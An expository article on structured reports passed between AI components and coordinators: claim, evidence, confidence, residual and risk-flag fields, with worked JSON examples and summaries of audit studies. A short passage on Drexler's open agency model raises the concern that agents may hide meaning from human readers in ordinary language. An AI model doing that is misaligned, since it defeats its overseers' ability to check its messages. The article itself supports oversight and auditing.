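# Structured reports from AI components: claims, confidence, evidence, unresolved issues and risk flags

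## What a structured report from an AI component is

Many AI systems divide a task among several components. A *component* is a model, an agent (a model that can take actions such as running commands) or an ordinary software tool that does one part of the task and returns a result. A *coordinator*, which may be a program, another model or a person, assigns the parts and combines the results. A *structured report* presents a component's result in named fields of fixed type, such as a version number or a list of sources, instead of prose. Structured reports are convenient because software can read them directly. They also matter for oversight, because a coordinator acts on results that it did not produce and often cannot repeat, and someone may later have to work out why the system got an answer wrong.

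For example, a company runs an online shop on top of a software library, a package of code that other people write and maintain. The shop uses version 4.2, and the company has to decide whether to upgrade to the newly released version 5.0. The coordinator splits the question among three components. One reads the release notes and lists the changes that could break the shop's code. Another installs version 5.0 in a test copy of the shop and runs the automated tests. The third searches public vulnerability databases, which list known security flaws by package and version.

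These jobs depend on one another. If the release notes show that version 5.0 drops a function for computing sales tax, the coordinator should order extra tests of the checkout page. Engineers use the term *handoff* for passing a result to a component that will rely on it, and any mistake in the result is passed on too. If the component that reads the notes misses the dropped function, the coordinator won't order the tests that would have exposed the problem, and the test results will show no problem.

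### Why free text is hard to build on

Suppose all three results arrive as prose. The release-notes result is "the upgrade looks mostly safe", the test result is "everything passed apart from a couple of flaky tests", and the security result is "nothing concerning turned up". Most people would go ahead with the upgrade, even though these sentences leave almost everything the decision depends on unclear. "Mostly safe" may cover a change that breaks the checkout page. The flaky tests may have failed for years on version 4.2 or started failing with 5.0. "Nothing concerning turned up" could describe either a thorough search with no hits or a search that timed out.

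Prose reports are also harder to compare. The release notes may describe version 5.0 while the test component, which was allowed to fetch the newest copy, installed 5.0.1. Each result is then correct for its own version, but the combined answer doesn't describe any single version. If every report has a required field for the exact version, a one-line program can find the mismatch. In prose, someone has to notice that a detail is missing, which is much harder than noticing that two details disagree. A coordinator that is itself a language model can easily make things worse by merging the three sentences into a fluent summary that sounds more certain than any of them.

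Companies that sell models advertise structured output partly as a way for agents to communicate. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) says that one agent's output can become another's formatted input, so the agents can work together without a translation layer. This claim concerns compatibility, and whether the receiving component can rely on what it gets depends on what the fields contain.

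Five kinds of content recur in proposals for such reports. A *claim* is a single true-or-false statement that someone can check separately, such as "all checkout tests pass on version 5.0". *Confidence* is the probability or grade that the component gives its own claim, and it is useful only if claims marked 90% turn out true about nine times in ten. *Evidence* is what the report cites to support the claim, such as a passage in the release notes, a test log or a database entry. A *residual* is anything the component leaves unsettled, such as tests it could not run. A *risk flag* is a warning, labelled by type, that a claim or an action needs a check, a stop or a human decision, for example because the new version would change how the shop stores card numbers.

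### How software enforces a schema

A *schema* is a machine-readable description of which fields a report must contain, what type of value goes in each, and which values are allowed. Developers usually write schemas for JSON, a text format made of named keys and their values. A schema for the security component could require a claim in text, a confidence between 0 and 1, a list of evidence, and a severity of "low", "medium" or "high".

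Asking a model for that form often works but sometimes fails. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI*, an August 2024 blog post, that the two methods OpenAI had offered until then, a JSON mode and a mechanism for calling functions, usually returned well-formed output but did not guarantee it. *Constrained generation* does guarantee it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The enforcing software rules out the tokens that would break the schema, and the model chooses from the rest. When the text reaches the severity field, only tokens that spell out one of the three permitted words can come next. Castillo argues in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* that, strictly speaking, only this method should be called "structured outputs", since prompting and JSON mode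 rely on the model to follow the schema without enforcing it.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the company combines the constraint with training to help its models understand complicated schemas. In its own tests of complex schema-following, the new GPT-4o model with Structured Outputs switched on scored 100%, while a GPT-4 model from the previous year scored less than 40%. Both the model and the method changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the constraint contributed. The tests also measured only whether the output followed the schema, so a report full of invented findings would have passed if it had the right form.

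The guarantee has exceptions that a coordinator has to plan for. According to the same OpenAI announcement, the output matches the schema as long as the model does not refuse the request and the response does not break off early. A refusal arrives in a separate field, where a program can detect it. If the security component declines to describe a software flaw because the request looks like one for help with hacking, the coordinator receives an explicit refusal, which it cannot easily mistake for an empty list of vulnerabilities.

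A separate program then *validates* the finished report by checking it against the schema, and rejects it if a field is missing or has the wrong type. A system with several components needs this step because some components are tools or models from other suppliers, with no constraint on their output, and even a constrained response can stop halfway. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, therefore goes too far for such a system when it lists as a benefit that developers no longer need to validate or retry badly formatted responses. Users also occasionally complain that the constraint itself fails. In *Structured Outputs not reliable with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described output with extra keys that the schema should have ruled out. One complaint does not establish a fault in the product, but validation takes very little computation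 and would catch the extra keys whatever their cause.

When constrained generation uses a schema that allows only "low", "medium" and "high", the software blocks every other answer. Unless it refuses, the component will return one of those words even when it has found nothing to base a rating on. It can report "unknown" only if whoever writes the schema includes that option.

### A valid report that is wrong

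The forum thread also contains a compact illustration of what a schema leaves unchecked. If a field called "routes" has the type text, the string "argah blargh" is a valid value for it. Nonsense of that kind is at least easy to spot. A more troublesome report looks sensible, like this one from the security component:

```json
{
  "claim": "No known vulnerability affects version 5.0.",
  "confidence": 0.97,
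  "evidence": [
    {
      "source": "public vulnerability database",
      "query": "example-cart 5.0",
      "results": 0
    }
  ],
  "residuals": [],
  "risk_flags": []
}
```

The validator accepts the report because every required field is present, the confidence is a number between 0 and 1, the evidence has its three parts, and empty lists are allowed. But the component missed a serious flaw because it searched the database for the package's old name. The maintainers renamed the package "example-cart-core" in version 5.0, and the database lists the flaw under the new name.

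The evidence field is accurate, since the query did return zero results. But an empty result doesn't establish that there is nothing to find, and no rule about types and fields checks that inference. The empty list of residuals is also ambiguous, because it looks the same whether the component checked for unresolved issues and found none or never checked.

A stricter schema helps only up to a point. The company could add a required field for the package's current name. This would at least prompt the component to consider the name, but it could still enter the old one. To catch the mistake, a program would have to compare the name with the maintainers' own listing, which is outside the report. *Schema validity*, meaning conformity to the required fields and types, shows that a coordinator can read the report but is no evidence that its contents are true.

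### What "auditable" requires

The false report is still more useful than "nothing concerning turned up", because an investigator can use it to find out what went wrong. Suppose the company upgrades and attackers break in through the flaw two months later. The investigator starts from the decision to upgrade and sees that it rested on three claims. The release notes and test logs support the claims based on them, so she can rule out the two components that made those claims. The security claim rested on a single search, and the record of that search shows that the query used the old package name. With only the prose version, she could not tell whether the query was wrong, the database was incomplete, or the coordinator had misread a warning.

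A report is *auditable*, in the sense used here, if a third party can later reconstruct what each claim rested on and find the step that failed, without help from the people who built the system. An auditable report may still be false. The audit trail has to extend beyond any single report to include what the coordinator did with each claim, because a coordinator can drop a warning or reword a claim until it no longer matches its evidence. The evidence also has to be preserved, since a link to a release-notes page is little use once the maintainers have edited the page.

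Industries with a longer history of safety engineering expect more than a readable record. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed the literature on audits of how the parts of an AI system fit together and used aerospace as a comparison. Aerospace certification calls for independent outside auditors, a systematic and traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the fault, so that a fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system. A structured report mainly helps with traceability. It cannot provide an independent auditor, and good reports on three separate components do not test how those components work together, as the mix-up between 5.0 and 5.0.1 shows.

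AI practice is some way from this standard. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treated integration as central to an audit. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed a method without applying an existing one. They also cite a count of responsible AI measures in which more than 57% target the model and only 3% target the full system. Their database searches ended in November 2024, so the review misses most of the recent work on systems of cooperating agents, and practice may have improved since. One fault on their aerospace list, which engineers call improper indication signalling, is directly relevant to reports between components. It occurs when part of a system fails without alerting the people concerned, who then make decisions with incomplete information. A security component that returns an empty list after a failed search is a small example of this fault.

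### The open agency model

The argument that AI components should exchange documents people can inspect is older than these product features. Eric Drexler's early 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model* contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In the *unitary agent* picture, a single system has goals, makes plans and acts on them, and the plans stay inside it, possibly unreadable and in effect secret. In an *open agency*, people supply the goals as prompts, generative models propose a variety of plans, and separate critics compare and assess them. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and schedules, while independent monitors watch the results and guide revisions.

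This design makes plans open to inspection almost as a by-product, because one component writes the plan and another has to be able to act on it. Drexler inferred that downstream components must be able to read a plan as a set of actions, that people may be able to read it too "(with caveats)", and that evaluators have good reason to reject a poorly explained plan. He argued against merging planning, decision, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process, at least for long tasks that draw on many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He saw no problem with using a unitary agent to drive a car. The roles are separate, but a single model could fill all of them. In the library example, one model under two different prompts could read the release notes and search the databases. The coordinator would still receive two separate reports, though any blind spot in the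 model could affect both.

The sequel, *Role Architectures*, which Drexler published in March 2023, extends the idea from plans to stored knowledge. Drexler recommends that components store any information they keep between tasks in a form people can interpret, so that people can audit its sources, content and uses. He concedes that this may be difficult because of trade-offs between safety and capability. Both essays argue from the structure of tasks and contain no experiments. Neither specifies what fields a report should have.

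A commenter on the sequel expected that AI systems that talk to one another in human language will start to encode things in it that a human reader cannot see, and that more training will make this worse. The problem applies to any scheme of readable messages. Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, agreed that using human language does not ensure that humans can interpret the messages. He added that capable systems could probably learn to explain each other's messages, but that it would be unwise to rely on this. His answer was to require readability when decisions are made. Models may communicate in opaque ways while they develop and test a proposal, but the proposal itself calls for concrete actions, which makes it interpretable in a basic way. Evaluators should favour proposals whose explanations withstand scrutiny.

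The reply is stronger for plans than for findings. The instruction "Install version 5.0" means whatever the installing program does with it, and a hidden message in those words would have little effect on the installation. The finding "No known vulnerability affects version 5.0" triggers no action that would reveal a mistaken or misleading use of words. Readers can check such a finding only by scrutinising the explanation, which they can't do properly unless the report gives the search query, the database and the date.

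## What each field should contain and which decision it serves

Each field takes a component some effort to fill in, so it is worth including only if the coordinator would sometimes decide differently without it. The faulty security report on version 5.0 had all five kinds of content but still led the company to make a bad upgrade, because its fields were too coarse.

### Claim

Each claim has to be a single statement because a coordinator accepts or rejects claims one at a time. "Version 5.0 drops the sales-tax function and breaks the checkout page" makes two claims. The first may be true and the second false, for instance if the shop never calls that function. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives similar advice to authors at the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. It recommends rating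 a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another. An author can then report that an effect is nearly certain if the cause occurs, even though the cause is doubtful.

A claim also needs a scope, a date and an identifier. The scope names exactly what the component examined, here the package and its full version number. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen without one. The records of an automated research system showed that it had taken a method proposed as an add-on to an existing model and built it as a replacement model, so any score from that test applies to the replacement. The date should record when the component made its check, since a vulnerability database can gain an entry an hour later. The identifier lets other reports point to the claim instead of rewording it, and lets the coordinator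 find everything that relied on the claim if it proves false.

Finally, the component should label how it came by each claim. It *observed* that the tests passed when it ran them, *inferred* that the checkout page will work, and *relayed* the maintainers' statement that the tax function is gone. If the coordinator doubts a claim, it can use the label to decide whether to repeat the observation, examine the reasoning, or go to the original source.

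US intelligence agencies share a related rule. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) known as ICD 203, requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, and to explain how a wrong assumption would affect a judgment. The Director reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to the intelligence community's web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

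The distinction between observation and inference matters just as much in routine data work. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI components that works out what the columns in brain-imaging data sets mean. The system records the facts about each column on an "Evidence Card" and tags each fact as observed, documented or inferred. One column, called "Dx", holds diagnosis codes, and no document states whether 0 or 1 stands for schizophrenia. The system can observe that the column contains codes, but it would have to infer that 1 means schizophrenia. If that inference were wrong, every patient in the data set would be labeled a healthy control, and every healthy control a patient.

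### Evidence

An evidence entry needs a working pointer to the source, the exact span that matters, and a mark for whether it supports or contradicts the claim. The pointer should lead to a stored copy. With the span, whoever checks the claim doesn't have to read a test log of several thousand lines to find one result. The mark lets the component record evidence against the claim. Suppose the database states that a flaw affects "all versions before 5.0", while a comment below the entry reports the same flaw in 5.0. If the schema has room only for supporting evidence, the component is likely to leave the comment out. ICD 203 likewise calls for analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information.

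A program can confirm that the pointer opens and that the quoted span occurs in the stored copy, but these checks don't establish that the span is relevant to the claim. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested what happens when evidence is irrelevant. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote structured audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. It received a package of evidence with each passage, which in some conditions included readings from inside a second model. In one condition, Yoo replaced those readings with ones in the same format from a different case. Qwen cited the mismatched readings almost as often as the correct ones, at 9.65 entries per report compared with 10.13.

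Human reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports with mismatched evidence at least 4 out of 5 for correctness and also at least 4 out of 5 for misuse of evidence. The auditor could read the policy passage, so it often reached a sound conclusion and then attached irrelevant citations to it. Only 3 of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. The pipeline checked that each report cited only entries it had been given, but irrelevant entries can pass that check. A larger model might have noticed the mismatch. Still, the number of citations is not a reliable sign of quality, so a coordinator needs a way to compare the span with the claim, at least for the claims that decide the outcome. In the library example, testing whether the span contains the right package name and version would catch many mismatches.

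### Provenance

Provenance covers who or what produced a claim, from which inputs and by which steps. The coordinator needs it when an input turns out to be bad. If the release-notes component read a draft that the maintainers later corrected, the coordinator has to find the claims that came from the draft and redo only those.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, has the most detailed vocabulary for how the items in a record relate to each other. It defines nine relations and sorts them into four families.

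| Family | Relation | Example from the library upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Support | The log line "212 passed, 0 failed" backs the claim that all checkout tests pass |
| Meaning | Contradict | A database entry for 5.0 conflicts with "no known vulnerability" |
| Meaning | Invalidate | The maintainers withdraw the release notes, so nobody should rely on the stored copy |
| Content | Derive | The component's list of breaking changes is a condensed form of the release notes |
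| Cause | Trigger | The dropped tax function leads the coordinator to order extra tests |
| Cause | Depend-on | The wording of the search query depends on the package name in the assignment |
| Procedure | Use | The test run takes the 5.0.0 package file as input |
| Procedure | Generate | The test run produces the log |
| Procedure | Update | The log of a second run replaces the first as the current version |

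Each family of relations is checked differently. A reader can check support and contradiction by comparing the two texts. Checking derivation means determining whether one text is a transformation of the other. Software can usually read procedural relations directly from a log. Causal relations take the most work to check, because someone normally has to change or remove the suspected cause and run the step again, unless the surrounding software started the step in response to a logged event. Order in time proves none of these relations, so tests that ran after the release notes came in weren't necessarily influenced by them.

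In the case of the faulty security report, a log would show every step working as designed. The error was that an empty search result was treated as support for the claim, and a log does not record that relation. A report can record support and contradiction in its evidence entries and procedural links in its provenance field, and leave causal relations to an investigator. The survey also labels each link by origin, and treats links that the component merely declares about itself as the weakest kind.

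The list of steps should include the checks a component ran and their results, because later components can't use a result they don't receive. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found that their own system checked that the rows of the clinical table matched the order of the brain images, but no later signal carried the result. When they deliberately shuffled half the rows, a program trained to tell patients from controls lost 57% of its advantage over chance on one data set and 81% on the other. The error did not show up in any of the measures they were monitoring.

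### Confidence

A number such as 0.97 means nothing unless the report specifies the event it refers to. In the faulty report, it could have been the probability that the search returned no results, that no public database lists a flaw, or that version 5.0 is safe to install. These events could have very different probabilities. The event should be one that somebody can later check, such as "the published attack works on the test copy of the shop". The report should also include how the component obtained the number, which may come from a testing tool's error rate over thousands of past runs or from a language model that generated it without such data.

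Reports should also state probability separately from the quality of the evidence. Two components might both report a 50% chance that the upgrade will slow down the checkout page, even though one ran forty speed tests with mixed results and the other ran none and chose the middle of the scale. A coordinator has little to gain from asking the first component again, but a great deal to gain from asking the second.

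Both institutional standards separate likelihood from confidence. ICD 203 has analysts express how likely an event is on a seven-step scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and forbids stating their confidence in the basis for the judgment in the same sentence. The IPCC's guidance derives confidence from the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the degree of agreement (low, medium or high), and warns readers not to interpret it as a probability. Its separate likelihood scale does not allow "about as likely as not" to be used to express a lack of knowledge, as the second component did.

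The standards differ on how to handle poor evidence. The IPCC guidance reserves likelihood for findings in which confidence is high or very high, and otherwise calls for a description of the evidence. ICD 203 urges analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. For reports between components, the IPCC's rule keeps an invented 0.5 out of later calculations. But the coordinator may have to decide anyway, and if the component gives no number, the coordinator will in effect supply its own. A reasonable compromise is to let the component leave the probability empty if it grades the evidence and gives a reason.

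Numbers express confidence better than words do. "Likely" means 55–80% in ICD 203 and 66–100% on the IPCC's scale, so a 60% chance is "likely" on the first scale and "about as likely as not" on the second. If a component reports confidence in words, its schema has to name the scale.

Both institutions have had difficulty applying their own rules. The National Intelligence University calls implementation "a struggle" because the directive did not define the levels of confidence and agencies interpreted them differently. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes that the IPCC has not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are still unclear. The 2010 note appears to be still in use, since *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper that the IPCC has not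 endorsed, cites it as the basis for the panel's confidence statements. If trained analysts struggle with these grades, a component's schema should tie them to something countable. For example, "robust" could require at least two independent sources, with two summaries of the same release notes counting as one.

### Residuals

The faulty report's empty list of residuals is ambiguous. The simplest fix is to replace it with a list of required checks, each with a result. Five results cover most cases: found something, found nothing, tried and failed, not tried, and not applicable. A coordinator can rely on "found nothing" as far as it trusts the check. If the result is "tried and failed", the coordinator should have the check tried again. If it is "not tried", the coordinator should decide whether the check is worth running.

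Someone other than the component has to write that list, because a component that has never encountered the name "example-cart-core" cannot list it as unsearched. In *ESAA-Security*, dos Santos Filho (2026) takes this approach to software security audits, defining 95 checks in 16 areas before the audit begins. He concedes that weak lists will produce audits that are well governed but weak in substance.

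Missing answers need the same care as missing checks. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues had two language models report, in a required true-or-false field, whether an earlier component's proposal matched their own. All 230 responses from each model were readable JSON, but the field was missing from 23 of one model's responses and 77 of the other's. The controlling program sent those cases to a person. If it had read a missing value as "false", it would have recorded a disagreement where the model had given no answer.

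The same mistake can distort an audit of finished work. In their study of AI research systems, Wang and colleagues sort claims into supported, drifted (the records contradict the claim) and unverifiable. In one task, all 16 claims that a system called InternAgent-1.5 made about what it had implemented were unverifiable, and the auditors confirmed no mismatches. The combined rate of drifted and unverifiable claims was therefore 100%, which could be misread as showing that the system misreported everything it built.

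Besides unfinished checks, residuals include any reasons to doubt a conclusion that remain after a component has completed every check. Safety engineers have long had to record such doubts in *assurance cases*. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) describes these as the evidence and arguments that justify confidence in claims about a system. Under the approach set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), engineers search for *defeaters*, or reasons the argument might fail, and the finished case records the ones they have answered. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single measurement can express confidence in a case and that the remaining doubts need separate treatment.

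*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) restates three kinds of leftover doubt from earlier work and adds a fourth. All four appear in the library example. *Evidential* doubt concerns the evidence, such as whether the vulnerability database is complete. *Deductiveness* doubt concerns the logic of a step, such as moving from "no entry" to "no vulnerability". *Interior* doubt applies where a step is logically valid but unsound in the setting where people will use the system. "Every tax rule passes its test, so the tax will be right" is valid if the tests cover every rule, but fails if the shop starts selling in a new country. *Contextual* doubt comes from outside the developer's control, as when researchers discover a new flaw next month. More checking before the upgrade would do little to reduce contextual doubt, but monitoring the system in use is one way to manage it.

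A component's report has to be far shorter than an assurance case, where experts can argue about each doubt at length. For each remaining doubt, it would be enough to name the claim it affects, the kind of doubt, and what would settle it. The coordinator acts on the last of these.

### Risk flags

Unlike an unresolved issue, which describes something unknown, a risk flag calls for a response, so it needs four parts: a type, a severity, the trigger that raised it, and the required response. The type determines who should look at it, since payment and licensing problems go to different people. The trigger identifies the claim or event behind the flag, so the coordinator knows what would have to change before anyone can clear it.

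A report has to state severity separately from probability. If there is a 5% chance that the upgrade exposes customers' card numbers, a coordinator that discards every claim below 50% will discard the most important item in the report. The IPCC's guidance likewise encourages authors to report on unlikely climate outcomes because some of them would have very large effects.

The required response should come from a short fixed list, and blocking should be rare because it can exclude usable data. In the brain-imaging system, the controlling program blocked one model from settling the meaning of an undocumented diagnosis column in one data set, which reduced the number of usable rows from 157 to zero. When Sabbaghziarani and colleagues bypassed the block, the model's reading matched the diagnosis labels in use on all 157 rows. The block followed the rules because no document supported the reading,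 but it prevented no apparent error in this case.

### A complete report and the coordinator's rules

Here is the security component's report on the library, this time with a list of checks that includes both package names:

```json
{
  "report_id": "sec-0142",
  "question": "Which known flaws affect example-cart-core 5.0.0?",
  "claims": [
    {
      "id": "C1",
      "text": "The public database lists one flaw for this version.",
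      "scope": "example-cart-core 5.0.0",
      "as_of": "2026-10-05T09:12Z",
      "basis": "observed",
      "evidence": [{"item": "E1", "relation": "supports"}],
      "confidence": null
    },
    {
      "id": "C2",
      "text": "The flaw lets an outsider change the price of an order.",
      "scope": "example-cart-core 5.0.0",
      "as_of": "2026-10-05T09:12Z",
      "basis": "relayed",
      "evidence": [{"item": "E1", "relation": "supports"}],
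      "confidence": null
    },
    {
      "id": "C3",
      "text": "An outsider could exploit the flaw in our shop.",
      "scope": "shop configuration 318 with example-cart-core 5.0.0",
      "as_of": "2026-10-05T09:20Z",
      "basis": "inferred",
      "evidence": [
        {"item": "E2", "relation": "supports"},
        {"item": "E3", "relation": "contradicts"}
      ],
      "confidence": {
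        "event": "The published attack changes a price in the test copy.",
        "probability": 0.6,
        "method": "model's own estimate",
        "evidence_quality": "limited"
      }
    }
  ],
  "evidence": [
    {
      "id": "E1",
      "source": "public vulnerability database, entry 0417",
      "stored_copy": "store/9f31",
      "span": "example-cart-core 5.0.0: remote users can alter prices via apply_discount"
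    },
    {
      "id": "E2",
      "source": "shop code, checkout.py, line 88",
      "stored_copy": "store/77ac",
      "span": "total = cart.apply_discount(order)"
    },
    {
      "id": "E3",
      "source": "shop firewall rules, line 14",
      "stored_copy": "store/c20d",
      "span": "reject requests that contain a price field"
    }
  ],
  "provenance": {
    "author": "security component, release 12",
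    "inputs": ["assignment 31", "maintainers' package listing"],
    "steps": ["search database", "search shop code", "read firewall rules"],
    "log": "store/log-5521"
  },
  "checks": [
    {"id": "K1", "check": "database, name example-cart", "result": "found nothing"},
    {"id": "K2", "check": "database, name example-cart-core", "result": "found something"},
    {"id": "K3", "check": "maintainers' security notices", "result": "tried and failed",
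     "reason": "site timed out twice"},
    {"id": "K4", "check": "run the published attack on the test copy", "result": "not tried",
     "reason": "component lacks permission"}
  ],
  "residuals": [
    {
      "claim": "C3",
      "kind": "untested assumption",
      "text": "The firewall rule may not cover orders from the mobile app.",
      "settled_by": "K4"
    }
  ],
  "risk_flags": [
    {
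      "type": "payment",
      "severity": "high",
      "trigger": ["C1", "C2"],
      "required_response": "block until a person clears it"
    }
  ]
}
```

Two of the claims have no probability. C1 doesn't need one because anyone can repeat the look-up behind it. The IPCC's guidance similarly lets authors state findings as facts when the evidence is overwhelming. C2 repeats information from the database, and the component has no independent basis for assigning it a probability.

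The coordinator can accept a claim, repeat a question, block the upgrade or escalate a decision to a person. Because these actions apply to different things, a single report can lead to all four.

| Action | When the coordinator takes it | What it does with this report |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a claim | The evidence opens, the span matches the claim and its scope, and nothing contradicts it | Accepts C1, and accepts C2 as the database's account |
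| Ask again | The report fails validation, a version differs from the other reports, or a required check is missing or failed | Retries K3, the maintainers' security notices |
| Block | A high-severity flag is open, or evidence contradicts a claim that the upgrade needs | Stops the upgrade to 5.0.0 |
| Escalate | Retries have run out, or the next step needs permission or judgment that only a person can supply | Asks an engineer whether to run the attack in K4 |

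C3 stays open because the evidence is mixed. The flag causes the block, regardless of C3's probability of 0.6, but that probability helps the company decide how to spend its engineers' time. At 0.6, running the attack on the test copy is well worth an hour, while at 0.01 the engineer might reasonably look at something else first. If the retry of K3 then finds a notice that version 5.0.1 fixes the flaw, the coordinator can't simply clear the flag and install 5.0.1, because the test results apply to 5.0.0. It has to send the new version back to all three components.

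The earlier faulty report would fail these rules. It has no result for "example-cart-core", so the coordinator would ask again, provided its list of checks takes the names from the maintainers' own listing.

### Four schemas compared

Some recent systems already use reports of this kind. The table compares the fields that the main description of each one names.

| | Policy-audit report (Yoo) | Evidence Card and proposal (Sabbaghziarani and colleagues) | RobotUse subagent report | ESAA-Security finding (dos Santos Filho) |
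|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Findings | Proposed label for a column | Outcome and reason | Status of one named check, with an explanation |
| Evidence | Passage spans and cited entries | Evidence identifiers and tagged facts | Current camera image | Code or configuration |
| Provenance | Source information with each entry | Structure and history of the file | Choices and revisions made on the way | Separate event log |
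| Confidence | Yes | None named | None named | None named |
| Residuals | Cautionary notes | Unresolved issues | Unresolved issues | None named |
| Risk and response | None named | Accept, recover, abstain or escalate | None named | Severity and suggested repair |

Yoo's design separates the policy passage, surface observations about it, and evidence from inside the second model. The passage is the final authority, so a reviewer can see when a finding depends on less reliable evidence. The design divides evidence more finely than most schemas do, although the mismatched citations show that the auditor model could still misuse these divisions.

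The Evidence Card is closest to the library rules. The model proposes one of the four actions, and an ordinary program decides whether the evidence permits it. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also tested directly whether one piece of information changes decisions, by giving models the same cases with and without an earlier component's proposal. For Gemma4-12B, seeing the proposal barely changed the share of labels that matched the reference (86% to 87%), but raised the share of correct actions from 41% to 83%. If the researchers had scored only the labels, the proposal would have seemed almost useless. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, the share of unsafe proposals rose from 20% to 35%, so extra information can also lead a component to propose unsafe actions more often. The reference answers came from the researchers' own rules, and they did not test the system without the cards, so the benefit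 of the cards is unknown.

In Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *RobotUse*, the report has a different job. A main agent gives a robot-controlling subagent a goal such as picking up a cup. The subagent keeps its detailed history to itself and returns a report when it has finished or when the goal needs rethinking. In the paper's notation, the main agent's history grows by one pair each time:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i \oplus (g_i, \rho(h^{(i)}))$$

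Here $g_i$ is the goal, $h^{(i)}$ is the subagent's full history, $\rho$ turns that history into a report, and $\oplus$ appends the pair. Whatever $\rho$ leaves out is lost to the main agent and to the program that revises the robot's written guidance between runs, because that program reads only the main agent's side. The system completed 45% of simulated attempts (54 of 120), compared with 38% for the rival CaP-X. These figures measure the whole design, so they don't isolate the report's contribution.

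ESAA-Security has the strictest format for individual findings but names no field for the component's confidence. The severity rating may therefore end up reflecting both danger and confidence, with a dangerous but doubtful finding marked "medium" as a compromise. Dos Santos Filho proposes comparing the design with a plain request for a security review and with a bare checklist, but reports no results.

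These designs share no common format, and the survey by Wang and colleagues lists a unified schema for such records among the field's open problems. A coordinator that takes reports from several suppliers therefore has to translate them. When a source schema has no field for confidence or unresolved issues, the coordinator should enter "not reported", because an empty list or a default number would look like something the supplier had reported.

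## Who should write the record: the component or the system around it

The complete security report on version 5.0.0 mixes records of events with the component's judgments. A search for "example-cart-core" is an event that the search software can log. The doubt about whether the firewall rule covers the mobile app is a judgment, and no log contains it. One position is that the component should write the whole report, constrained by required fields and automatic checks. The other is to rely only on records that the component cannot write or change.

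### The case for letting the component report

The component has information that is available nowhere else. When it read the firewall rules and could not tell whether they covered the mobile app, the log showed only that it opened a file. The log also leaves out the component's assumptions, such as treating the test copy of the shop as identical to the live one, and its reasons for trusting one source over another. The coordinator gets this information only if someone asks the component for it.

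Self-reports are also easy to obtain. Many companies can use a model only through its supplier's interface, so they can't inspect its internal computations, but they can require it to answer in a fixed format. An empty required field also shows readers an omission they would probably miss in prose.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of that last advantage in *EAIR*. They built simulated office workflows in which several AI agents share a job. In one, five service agents may each pay a customer up to $20, but their combined payments must stay under $40. The researchers gave a separate auditing agent 100 recorded runs, 44 of which contained the failure that the workflow was designed to test. The auditor saw the messages, tool calls, documents and policies, but not the answers.

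The "full contract" required each finding to state the point between agents where a rule failed, the first abnormal step, the consequence, a severity, a confidence and a repair plan. Each piece of evidence needed a step identifier and an exact quotation of at most 300 characters. A program rejected the report if a cited step did not exist, if the quotation did not appear in that step, or if the overall verdict was inconsistent with the list of findings. For comparison, the same model audited the same runs with a short prompt and answered in free text.

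| Auditing model | Format | Schema-valid reports | Seeded failures flagged | Findings with citations that all resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full contract | 100 of 100 | 44 of 44 | 80 of 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Free text | Not applicable | 43 of 44 | 42 of 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Full contract | 100 of 100 | 44 of 44 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Full contract | 100 of 100 | 41 of 44 | 70 of 73 |
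| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | Full contract | 97 of 100 | 18 of 44 | 21 of 28 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the contract raised the share of findings that a program could trace back to the recording from 48% to 99%. It didn't help the model find failures. The free-text auditor flagged all 44, but the program that extracted its answers missed one because of an unusual heading. Free-text findings averaged 10.7 quotations each, but 55 of the 100 reports had no step identifiers, so a reader would have to search the recording for each quotation.

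The contract combined a schema with investigation tools, citation instructions and a validity check before submission, and Ma and colleagues ran each setup only once, so the schema's own contribution is unknown. A citation that resolves shows only that the quotation exists. The quotation can still be irrelevant, as with Yoo's mismatched evidence.

The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without the seeded failure, compared with 42 under free text. These reports may be correct, because a run can break some other rule. A second model, GPT-5 mini, reviewed the 37 findings that the contract auditor filed on those runs and judged all of them supported.

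### Valid reports without an inspection

Ma and colleagues conclude that the contract, not the model, makes findings checkable. The Grok result is hard to reconcile with this, because a quarter of the citations failed to resolve under the same contract. The missed failures are more worrying, since nearly all of Grok's reports were valid, yet it filed no finding on 72 of the 100 runs, including 26 with a seeded failure.

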